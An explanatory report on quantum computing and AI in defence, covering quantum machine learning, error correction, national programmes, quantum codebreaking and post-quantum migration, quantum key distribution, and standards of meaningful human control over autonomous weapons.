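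Some researchers hope that quantum machine-learning models will need fewer settings, learn from less data, or represent complicated probability distributions more efficiently. Wenting He reports mathematical proofs that certain quantum models should perform well on examples they have not seen. Such proofs typically assume that the new examples resemble the training data, but an enemy will try to make them different. She also cites early studies of intrusion detection, drone path planning and swarm coordination, but found no real-world demonstration of a quantum model outperforming state-of-the-art classical AI.

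Loading the data is one obstacle to analysing images on a quantum computer. A thermal image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 brightness values. Fourteen qubits have 16,384 weights between them, enough to hold the whole image, but loading arbitrary values into those weights takes roughly 10,000 operations. Each measurement destroys the state, so the program has to load the image again for every run. Estimating a score to within about one percentage point may take 2,500 runs, or 25 million operations. At a tenth of a microsecond each, that comes to 2.5 seconds, during which a Shahed drone flies about 125 metres. The cheap chips on attack drones can check many frames in that time.

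Noise makes this worse, because even the most advanced superconducting processors would almost never complete 10,000 operations without an error. Wenting He expects near-term military systems to be hybrids, in which ordinary computers prepare the data and a quantum processor handles one difficult step. For the thermal image, a conventional network might first reduce the 10,000 values to ten, but that step would include most of the work of recognising the drone.

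Researchers have also learned to distrust some theoretical speed-ups. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that, given comparable access to the data, removed the supposed exponential advantage of a well-known quantum algorithm for recommending products. Many quantum circuits are also hard to train, because the slope that the training program follows becomes exponentially flatter as the number of qubits grows, until the program can't determine which way to adjust the settings. Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that ordinary computers can often simulate the circuits known to avoid this problem.

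The prospects are better when the problem is itself quantum. Chemists can specify a molecule with a short list of atoms, so the data-loading problem mostly disappears, but the joint state of its electrons may take far more numbers to describe than an ordinary computer can store. Wenting He suggests that quantum computers could produce accurate chemical data for training classical AI models, which could then search for new materials or drugs. The Pentagon seems to agree. It expects applications in chemistry, materials science and physics to help it develop new weapons, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026). Those gains would come from laboratories and factories years before any battle, rather than from a quantum processor in an air-defence headquarters.

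### How AI helps to correct quantum errors

At present, AI probably helps quantum computing more than quantum computing helps AI, particularly in error correction. The simplest code stores one bit in three qubits, as 000 or 111. The machine checks whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third agree, without measuring any individual value. If only the first check fails, the first qubit has probably flipped and the machine can correct it. The code fails only when at least two qubits flip, which happens about 0.03% of the time if each has a 1% chance of flipping.

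Real codes use many more qubits, because they must also catch a second type of error that affects phases. Their checks can fail too, so a program called a decoder works out the most likely errors from a long series of imperfect results. A superconducting machine produces a new set of results about every microsecond, and if the decoder is slower than that, the backlog grows. Neural networks suit this task because they can learn the noise patterns of a particular chip. In 2024 Google DeepMind's neural decoder, AlphaQubit, made 6% fewer errors on data from a Google chip than a very accurate but slow conventional decoder, and 30% fewer than a faster one. That version of AlphaQubit was too slow to correct errors on a superconducting chip as it ran.

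Wenting He adds that AI can help design qubits and tune the equipment that controls them. Developers can test these uses now on existing machines, and a modest improvement is worth having, but they still need better hardware.

In December 2024 Google published results from its Willow chip that show how much hardware a reliable logical qubit might need. The researchers built one logical qubit from 101 physical qubits, with an error rate of 0.143% per round of correction. Each increase in the size of the code roughly halved that rate. If that trend continued, a logical qubit with an error rate of one in a million would need about 1,457 physical qubits. A team at the University of Science and Technology of China reported a similar experiment a year later, but its error rate fell by less with each increase in code size.

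Other designs use fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. In November 2025, Quantinuum reported 48 error-corrected logical qubits on a machine with 98 physical ones. These two results are not directly comparable, because a small code yields more logical qubits but protects each one less. A count of logical qubits is informative only alongside their error rate and the number of operations they can perform.

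### National programmes and their target dates

Budget figures need similar care. The Pentagon's $350 million initiative of October 2026 combines about $200 million for four companies in a testing programme with a loan of about $150 million to the American company PsiQuantum. According to The Vanguard USA's *PsiQuantum gets $150M conditional Pentagon loan commitment*, PsiQuantum will receive none of the loan until it has met a list of financial, legal and technical conditions.

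DARPA is using its testing programme, the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, to find out whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs. Companies can receive up to $1 million to describe a concept (Stage A), up to $15 million to plan its development (Stage B), and up to $300 million to have government experts test whether the machine can be built and will work (Stage C). In October 2026, Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in Stage C. IonQ says its agreement runs through 2029, and that anything beyond the initial funding depends on future budgets and on DARPA.

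Companies in Stage C are not necessarily ahead of the others. DARPA lists Google in Stage A and Quantinuum in Stage B, although both have published some of the strongest error-correction results. DARPA considers it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because the companies face different obstacles. If six companies each had an independent 15% chance, for example, the chance of at least one success would be 62%. A shared obstacle, such as a lack of valuable problems to run, would lower that chance. Success would not necessarily help military planners, since a machine that paid for itself in chemistry would meet DARPA's definition.

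France's programme, PROQCIMA, is more directly military. *French defense ministry picks startups to develop quantum computers* (Ruitenberg, 2024) reports that the defence ministry signed agreements worth up to €500 million with five start-ups in March 2024. The budget is smaller than that maximum. France's military spending law for 2024–2030 set aside €120 million for quantum technology of all kinds, and the government proposed another €200 million in April 2026, according to LeMagIT's *Le gouvernement triple le budget du quantique de défense*. The ministry is also paying for a five-year project to build a French programming platform that can work with classified data, which Boero (2026) describes in *Thales, Bull et le CEA vont écrire le logiciel des ordinateurs quantiques*.

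Pasqal, one of the five start-ups, left PROQCIMA in October 2026, which it attributed to a shift towards commercial work. *Pasqal pépite du quantique éjecté d'un programme militaire* (chabl, 2026), a post on an investors' forum, cites a report in the newspaper La Tribune that the ministry had removed Pasqal because its Nasdaq listing might weaken French control of the technology. A forum post is weak evidence of the ministry's motives, but the concern is plausible in a programme meant to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers.

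China has made quantum technology a priority in its plan for 2026–2030. UA.News' *Pentagon announces $350m quantum computing initiative*, citing the South China Morning Post, adds that China's armed forces are reportedly developing more than ten experimental tools for quantum cyberwarfare. This does not show that any of them works. India's National Quantum Mission, approved in 2023 with about $730 million over eight years, aims for machines with 50 to 1,000 physical qubits. That is a modest goal, because even 1,000 physical qubits would not be enough to make one logical qubit of the quality projected from Willow. The summary of NATO's quantum strategy published in January 2024 sets no target for the size of a quantum computer.

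*Pentagon Unveils $350 Million In Quantum Computing Initiatives* (Frudd, 2026) reports a White House goal for 2028, and IBM and the French start-up Alice & Bob have announced target dates of their own. Alice & Bob's current machine has 18 "cat" qubits, which partly correct their own errors (Clubic, *Le calculateur quantique à qubits de chat d'Alice & Bob*).

| Programme or company | Target | Date | Source |
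|---|---|---|---|
| White House | A quantum computer able to support advanced scientific research | 2028 | Frudd |
| IBM | Its first fault-tolerant system | 2029 | IBM |
| Alice & Bob | 100 logical qubits | 2030 | Clubic |
| PROQCIMA | Two prototypes, leading later to machines with 2,048 logical qubits | 2032 | LeMagIT |
| Quantum Benchmarking Initiative | At least one machine worth more than it costs | 2033 | DARPA |

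The prototype design in PROQCIMA has 128 logical qubits. Projections from Willow, which has 105 physical qubits, suggest that each logical qubit would need 1,457 physical ones. The prototype would then need about 190,000 physical qubits, and a machine with 2,048 logical qubits would need about 3 million. Alice & Bob and IBM are counting on designs that need far fewer, which is reasonable, but neither has yet shown one working at that scale. Patrick Pailloux, who heads the French defence procurement agency, said he didn't know when a quantum computer would solve the encryption problems his agency cares about.

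IBM plans to build a machine with 200 logical qubits by 2029. That would provide one qubit for each interceptor-missile pair in the 20-by-10 problem, which a classical solver can already handle on a laptop.

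## Quantum codebreaking and the protection of military communications

IBM's planned 200 logical qubits would not be enough to break an encryption key either, because on current estimates that takes more than a thousand. Still, the theory behind quantum codebreaking is much stronger than the theory behind quantum planning or machine learning. Codebreaking also matters before anyone builds a machine capable of it, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

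### What public-key encryption protects

Suppose a drone unit sends video to a headquarters it has never contacted before. The unit encrypts the video with a symmetric cipher, usually AES, which needs the same secret key at both ends. Public-key encryption lets them agree on that key without meeting. The headquarters publishes a public key and keeps a matching private key, and the unit's software uses the public key to set up a shared key that an eavesdropper can't work out. The headquarters also signs orders and software updates with a private key, and the drone checks each signature with the matching public key. Anyone who could calculate private keys from public ones could watch the video and send the drone a false order.

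An RSA public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes. In RSA-2048, *N* has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. Elliptic-curve software adds a known point on a curve to itself a secret number of times and publishes the result. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes or the secret number with an ordinary computer. A 256-bit curve is about as secure as RSA with a 3,072-bit *N*, according to *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026). The shorter elliptic-curve keys suit slow radio links.

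### Factoring by finding a period

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that breaks both kinds of scheme. For RSA, it turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. Take *N* = 21 and divide successive powers of 2 by it. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 6. Since 2⁶ leaves a remainder of 1, 21 must divide

2⁶ − 1 = (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1) = 7 × 9.

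The largest number that divides both 21 and 7 is 7, and the largest that divides both 21 and 9 is 3, so the factors are 7 and 3. An ordinary computer does this last step quickly even for huge numbers. If a starting number gives an odd period or no useful factors, the programmer tries another.

For a 2,048-bit *N*, the period may be hundreds of digits long, so no ordinary computer can list the remainders until they repeat. A quantum computer puts the exponent into a superposition of all its possible values and calculates all the remainders together. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then makes the weights cancel except at values related to the period. A measurement yields one of those values, and an ordinary computer works out the period from it. Elliptic curves have a similar repeating pattern.

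AES has no known pattern of this kind. The best general quantum attack on it is Grover's search, which would need about 0.8 × 2⁶⁴ steps to find a 128-bit key. At a millionth of a second per step, the search would take about 460,000 years, and a million machines sharing the work would still need 460 years. The US standards institute NIST therefore accepts symmetric ciphers with at least 128 bits of security, as MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports.

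### How the estimated machine shrank

*Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 3 million physical qubits. This deliberately simplified estimate multiplies 4,096 logical qubits by 729 physical qubits each.

In 2012, Fowler and colleagues estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take around a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million in 2019. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, reduced it to below one million while assuming the same hardware, so this twentyfold fall came entirely from better methods. The most important one replaces arithmetic on 2,048-bit numbers with arithmetic on their remainders after division by thousands of small primes, so the machine never has to hold the full number. Gidney also packed idle logical qubits more tightly. Using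 fewer qubits means the calculation needs more operations and takes days instead of hours.

Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography takes a smaller quantum computer because the keys are shorter. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes, again assuming an error rate of 0.1%. They withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers, but published a cryptographic proof that lets others check the operation counts.

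The other large reductions of 2026 depend on different hardware. The Pinnacle design by Webster and colleagues uses error-correcting codes that fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones, but it needs connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses atoms that lasers can move as its qubits. The 10,000 in its title is a minimum, and its detailed estimates for RSA-2048 are between 67,000 and 102,000 qubits. Atomic qubits also operate more slowly than superconducting ones.

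The lowest figure in the table, from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), deserves the most caution. Researchers at Alice & Bob, which makes cat qubits, led the work. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, they assume a cat qubit can go 100 years without a bit flip, but the company has so far achieved 44 minutes. If a flip occurs about every hour, the estimate doubles to 45,000 qubits.

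| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Run time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% error rate, links between neighbours only |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | 0.1% error rate, links on a flat chip |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Links between distant qubits |
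| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Almost no bit flips |

AI has begun to contribute to these estimates. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for more efficient circuits. Their best designs need up to 78.6% fewer Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that account for most of the computation. However, the designs with fewer than a billion Toffoli gates use about 2,400 logical qubits, compared with 1,435 in Gidney's main design, and the smallest possible machine shrinks only from 1,323 logical qubits to 1,306. The results therefore point to a shorter run much more than a smaller machine, and the researchers give no figure for physical qubits.

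None of these machines has been built, and current chips like Willow have only about a hundred qubits. Inferring a date from the estimates also requires predicting how quickly engineers will scale up the hardware.

### Messages recorded now and read later

An eavesdropper can record a satellite link today, including the exchange that set up its key, and store the recording until a quantum computer can recover the key. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how much anyone has stored, but recording is cheap and hard to detect.

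The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for deciding how urgent the problem is. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must last, *y* the years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until a codebreaking machine exists. If

*x* + *y* > *z*,

an adversary will be able to read some messages while they still matter. Take secrets that must last 25 years, a migration of 8 years and a machine in 10 years. The sum is 33, far more than 10. A message sent today would be readable 15 years too early. One sent just before the migration ends would be readable 23 years too early. Even an overnight migration would leave messages from the past 15 years at risk if anyone had recorded them.

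By contrast, the position of a gun that will move tomorrow only needs to stay secret until then. Its *x* is close to zero, so a migration that ends in year 8 will protect it from a quantum computer that arrives in year 10. Replacing signatures is also less urgent, because a recorded signature is of no use later. An attacker has to forge a new one while the drone still trusts the old scheme.

An adversary with one quantum computer couldn't read everything it had stored, because many networks create a new key for every session. The computer would break about 52 RSA keys a year at a week per key, or more than 50,000 elliptic-curve keys a year at ten minutes per key. Its speed therefore matters as well as its arrival date.

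### The replacement schemes, and what AI has found in them

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that Shor's algorithm doesn't solve. In August 2024 NIST published its first three standards, including ML-KEM, which establishes shared keys, and ML-DSA, the main scheme for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM hides a secret in a long list of equations whose answers each contain a small random error. School algebra would recover the secret if the answers were exact, but no known method can recover it from the inexact answers with a practical amount of computation. The designers kept the keys short by building the equations from blocks with a regular internal pattern, so cryptographers call these lattices "structured".

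AI systems now look for weaknesses in such schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a symmetry in HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. Two years of expert review had missed the weakness, which the model found in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. Exploiting it reduces the work needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack runs from start to finish, so others can check it. Keyfactor, a company that sells encryption management, writes that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

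The model also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack poses no threat to military traffic because it covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a more unsettling result, a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of structured lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that 21 independent cryptographers reviewed the algorithm and found that, at the sizes in use, it needs far more computation than known attacks. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports their assessment that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions. The algorithm improves relative to known attacks only as the blocks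 get larger, whereas larger versions of the standards use more blocks of the same size.

In a statement reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The reviewers still advised organisations to keep migrating away from RSA and elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. They also recommended hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. The result gives armed forces a reason to buy equipment whose encryption they can replace again.

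### Deadlines, and equipment that lasts for decades

NIST will discourage the use of quantum-vulnerable encryption schemes after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). The Pentagon's June 2026 strategy calls for an earlier move to new encryption, by 2030 on high-impact systems and by 2031 across the force, but the implementation plan was still unpublished in mid-November, as MeriTalk's *DOD CIO to Release Implementation Plan for PQC Strategy Soon* reports. NIST says earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years after standardisation. At that pace, a transition counted from 2024 would finish between 2034 and 2044. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop in *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* that even 2031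 was "way too late", because adversaries can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

Militaries must find their old encryption before they can replace it. A November 2025 memo ordered Pentagon organisations to list all the cryptography they use, including in weapons and uncrewed systems (summarised in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Orders Rapid Shift to Post-Quantum Crypto*). Replacing old encryption is harder than finding it, partly because engineers can send new software to a satellite but not a new encryption chip. If the satellite accepts only updates signed with an elliptic-curve key, they must also replace that check before anyone can forge the signature. A missile may spend decades in storage, and changing its encryption can mean opening it, testing it again and updating every launcher that communicates with it. Allies who share the equipment have to change at the same time.

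Post-quantum signatures are slow to send over narrow-band radio. At 2,400 bits a second, a 64-byte elliptic-curve signature adds about 0.2 seconds to a transmission, while the smallest ML-DSA signature, at 2,420 bytes, adds about 8 seconds. Preuß Mattsson, in *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*, warns that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are too large to use on the most constrained civilian radio networks, and that banning elliptic curves would probably push users towards shared symmetric keys. If a whole group shares one key, the capture of a single radio exposes everyone in it. Under the Pentagon memo, Pentagon organisations must phase out such pre-shared keys as a quantum defence by the end of 2030, though systems that used symmetric key distribution before 2010 are exempt. Some narrow-band radios may therefore need replacing.

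The Pentagon is also looking for a stopgap, and in August 2026 it asked companies for software that could protect data without changing existing hardware, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Seeks Software-Only Encryption Solutions for Post-Quantum Transition*. Such software could help with laptops and servers, but a sealed radio with no spare memory can't run it.

### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) bases its security on physics instead of a mathematical problem. In the best-known version, the sender encodes each bit in a single photon, using one of two settings chosen at random. The receiver also picks a setting at random for each photon. Afterwards, the two sides compare settings publicly and keep only the bits for which the settings matched. An eavesdropper who measures every photon and sends on a replacement will choose the wrong setting half the time, which makes a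 quarter of the kept bits wrong. If the two sides compare 50 of the kept bits, the chance of seeing no error is less than one in a million.

The main Western security agencies don't want quantum key distribution (QKD) used for sensitive systems. *Quantum Machine Learning Protection of Military Quantum Key Distribution* (Bin Junaid, 2026) summarises the objections of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and reports that the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies reached a similar conclusion. QKD doesn't prove who is at the other end, so users still need signatures or a key they already share. It also needs special hardware, which is expensive and open to attack. For example, an attacker can use a bright light to take control of the receiver's detectors and learn the key without raising the error rate. The Pentagon's 2025 memo barred QKD for security functions unless officials granted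 an exception.

Distance also limits how keys can be sent. Good optical fibre loses about 90% of photons every 50 km, so only one in ten billion survives 500 km. Ordinary amplifiers can't make up for the loss because they can't copy a quantum state. China's network of more than 10,000 km therefore passes keys through relay stations, and anyone who controls a relay can read the keys that pass through it.

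QKD's supporters can reply that its security doesn't depend on a mathematical problem that somebody may solve later. If authentication holds during the exchange and the hardware is sound, an adversary who records the public messages sent after the photons gains nothing from a better computer in 20 years. The lattice result has strengthened this argument. Newer designs also mean that users don't have to trust the detectors, and governments can guard relays on their own territory. NATO's strategy treats QKD as a possible later addition to post-quantum cryptography.

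The argument for quantum key distribution (QKD) is weaker in practice, because most systems use the resulting key in AES, so an attacker can still try to break the cipher. Sending random keys by courier also avoids relying on a mathematical problem for key exchange, and it needs no quantum hardware. QKD could make sense as an extra layer on a short fibre between two fixed headquarters. It can't do much for drones, tanks or submarines, which have no fibre connection. Post-quantum software can protect at least some of their links without one.

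## What human control requires and how it fails

A secure link lets an operator call off a weapon, and a valid signature proves the order is genuine. But an operator who doesn't know what the weapon is about to hit has no reason to send that order. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have tried for more than a decade to define what else control requires. Their definitions overlap but lead to different conclusions about the same weapon.

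### A search for radars, judged by four standards

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy, for example, searches for radar transmissions and dives onto their source. Bode writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that people usually approve these weapons' strikes, but that some munitions appear able to strike without approval.

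Suppose a commander knows that the enemy has air-defence radars somewhere in a 20 by 20 km area, and sends a munition to search it for two hours. The munition compares each signal it receives with a stored library and dives at the first match. Nobody looks at the radar before the strike, so this is an autonomous weapon, and the library is its target profile.

The British group Article 36 (2016) coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and explained it in a paper for UN talks. It started from the premises that most people reject a machine using force with no human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't in control. On this view, meaningful control requires predictable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

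The word "attacks" matters as much as "meaningful". The law of war requires the people who plan an attack to judge a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. An attack may include several explosions, but it needs limits in space and time. Without them, a commander could approve a whole campaign as one attack without judging the unlawful strikes within it. Article 36 concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. A strict reading of this rules out letting a munition search for radars, because nobody has judged the particular radar it will hit.

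A smaller area and a shorter search would help, though Article 36 sets no figure for either. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any hour that a displaced family will camp beside a given radar. The chance is about 10% over two hours and 37% over nine.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They don't insist on a judgement just before each strike. Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether it does so depends on what it would have done if the facts had been different. They give the example of a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have labelled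 a husky in the snow a wolf.

The munition has a similar weakness. It responds to a pattern of pulses, usually from a military radar, but not to whether there is a school next door. This hardly matters in an empty desert. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can satisfy the tracking condition partly by arranging the surroundings, much as a separate lane would keep a driverless car away from cyclists it can't handle.

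Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and can recognise that others may rightly hold that person responsible for the results. A commander who uses the munition in a town, knowing that it will ignore civilians and not caring, can meet both conditions. The weapon does what the commander wants, so the commander controls it and is also committing a crime. The philosophers accept this consequence because they regard control as necessary for acceptable conduct but not sufficient.

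Most of the limits proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concern the circumstances of use. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats each selection and engagement of a target as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The user must therefore judge every possible strike in advance, which is feasible only if few outcomes are possible. The ICRC wants binding rules that confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. A hotel housing soldiers wouldn't qualify, because it may soon return to civilian use.

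The rules would also limit the duration, area and number of strikes, and exclude places where civilians are present. A person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off where feasible, and the weapon should otherwise destroy or disable itself. Under these criteria, the search could be acceptable in a desert but not in a town.

The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects users can't understand, predict and explain, and it lists weapons that use machine learning as likely examples. A munition that matches signals against a fixed library could therefore be allowed while one that uses a neural network is banned, even if the network made fewer mistakes. The concern is most convincing for software that keeps learning after launch. A network with frozen settings doesn't change in flight, although its users may still be unable to explain its output.

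The US standard is the most permissive. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An official paper from 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, sets no single level for every case. In the US view, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. A trained commander could therefore send a well-tested munition to find the radars, and perhaps to search around a town if the expected harm was lawful.

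The table applies each standard to three versions of the mission.

| Standard | Located radar in a desert, 20 minutes | Unlocated radars in a desert, two hours | Unlocated radars around a town, two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably acceptable | Doubtful, because nobody has judged the specific radar | Unacceptable |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | In control, if someone understands the weapon and accepts responsibility | The same | Out of control, if the commander wants to spare civilians |
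| ICRC | Acceptable with supervision or self-destruction | Acceptable if the limits are tight enough | Unacceptable |
| Department of Defense | Acceptable | Acceptable | Possibly acceptable |

The American wording may change, as the White House has ordered a rapid update of the directive. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, then asked how the Pentagon would offset the risks of any revision that reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should replace the existing phrase with "meaningful human control". The Senate Armed Services Committee has kept the existing phrase in its draft defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Putting "appropriate" into statute would give the term more force but would not clarify what it means.

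### Conditions that an inspector could test

A military can claim to meet any of these standards, so outsiders need something they can check. Bode (2026) calls control "nominal" when people only appear to exercise it. An inspector could look for nominal control by testing for six conditions: information, understanding, time, authority to refuse, ability to stop, and responsibility. These conditions apply to decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

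*Information* means the facts that bear on this particular strike. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, imagines an officer who receives a target recommendation at 02:47. An ally supplied the model, and the ally's intelligence cell, whose members the officer has never met, spent 16 hours recording activity at the target site. The inspector could compare what was on the officer's screen with everything the two forces knew. At Minab, that comparison would have revealed an analyst's note about changes at the site, stored in a system that the targeting database couldn't access.

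An officer can have all the facts and still misjudge the weapon, so *understanding* needs its own test. The inspector might describe 20 situations, such as a civilian weather radar or an enemy radar that switches off halfway through the dive, and ask the officer what the munition would do in each. Trials would supply the correct answers. This understanding is hard to achieve, partly because a general also has a battle to run. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the chance of enemy tampering, and whether staff could deactivate it at once.

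*Authority to refuse* is easy to write into a manual, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that it is missing in practice. If staff approve 98% of recommendations, the software may be very good or the staff may have stopped checking. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons among the X-rays. A headquarters could likewise insert files with known errors, with a safeguard to stop anyone from acting on them. Whether reviewers catch 90 out of 100 or only five would show if the review is real. The inspector should also find out what happened to the careers of officers who refused recommendations.

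The *ability to stop* a strike depends on a few seconds. A munition that begins its dive 1,500 metres from the target at 100 metres a second will arrive in 15 seconds. If the operator takes six seconds to notice a problem, five to decide and two to send the order, two seconds remain. If a jammer delays the order by three seconds, it arrives too late. Only an unannounced drill with a realistic radio link would show whether operators have enough time.

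*Responsibility* requires a particular person who understood the weapon's limits and expected to answer for its use. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official gives the Pentagon's position that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command rather than the software. Investigators then know whom to question after a mistake, but there may have been no one who could have prevented it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap in responsibility that can arise even when everyone means well. The programmers know the weapon's weaknesses and assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

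Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for failing to meet another. An officer with excellent information but only four seconds to use it is not in control, and an average score across the six conditions would hide that.

### Eighty-six seconds per target

The remaining condition, time, has caused the most alarm, largely because of the figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Epic Fury. That is one target every 86 seconds on average, so many people conclude that nobody can have reviewed the targets properly.

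A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours doesn't by itself show that human review was meaningless, because reviewers can work in parallel. Spending thirty minutes on each target would take 500 hours. That requires about 21 reviewers at any moment, or 63 people in three eight-hour shifts, a number that a large headquarters can easily staff. Staff may also have reviewed many of the targets weeks earlier.

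It also does not show that a proper review took place. With five reviewers on duty instead of 21, each target would get about seven minutes. If 21 analysts each spend half an hour per file but a single duty officer has to sign every file, that officer has at most 86 seconds per target. Dividing the day into shifts doesn't help, because only one officer is on duty at a time. Whether 86 seconds is enough depends on whether the officer is checking the analysts' work or only confirming that they did it. Staff rosters and time-stamped logs would settle these questions, but the Pentagon has published neither.

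A more ambitious goal leaves much less time for review. Vision of Humanity reports an American objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. At 30 minutes per decision, that would require 500 reviewers working at once. Emelia Probasco's study of one US Army corps, *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), reports that the corps believed about 20 people with Maven could match a targeting operation that had once needed more than 2,000. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds. However, the corps also counted rejected targets as decisions, and an analyst can dismiss an obvious false alarm in a moment. Admiral Cooper's remark about processes that now take seconds described how fast the tools worked, not how fast people decided, although Vision of Humanity takes it as apparent confirmation that US forces have reached the goal.

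Short reviews can also be a choice. One Israeli officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 working days for 50 officers, which is a large but manageable task for an army. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* defends the Israeli procedures and describes later stages of corroboration, including review by legal advisers. Records of how long those stages took would be far more persuasive than a description.

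Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that control must cover the speed and scale of operations and stay within people's cognitive capacities. An inspector could turn this into a rule by measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch at different speeds and capping the number of targets per reviewer at the point where they start to catch fewer.

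### The Patriot shootings and the evidence on automation bias

Even with enough time, people may approve a wrong recommendation because a machine made it. In the best-known military examples, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March, as a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found the software's criteria too broad, because they covered many types of missile from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to use. The Tornado's identification signal was not working. The battery was waiting for its communications equipment and had poor contact with its headquarters. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

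The Patriot crew was formally in the loop, but the inquiry found that the army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

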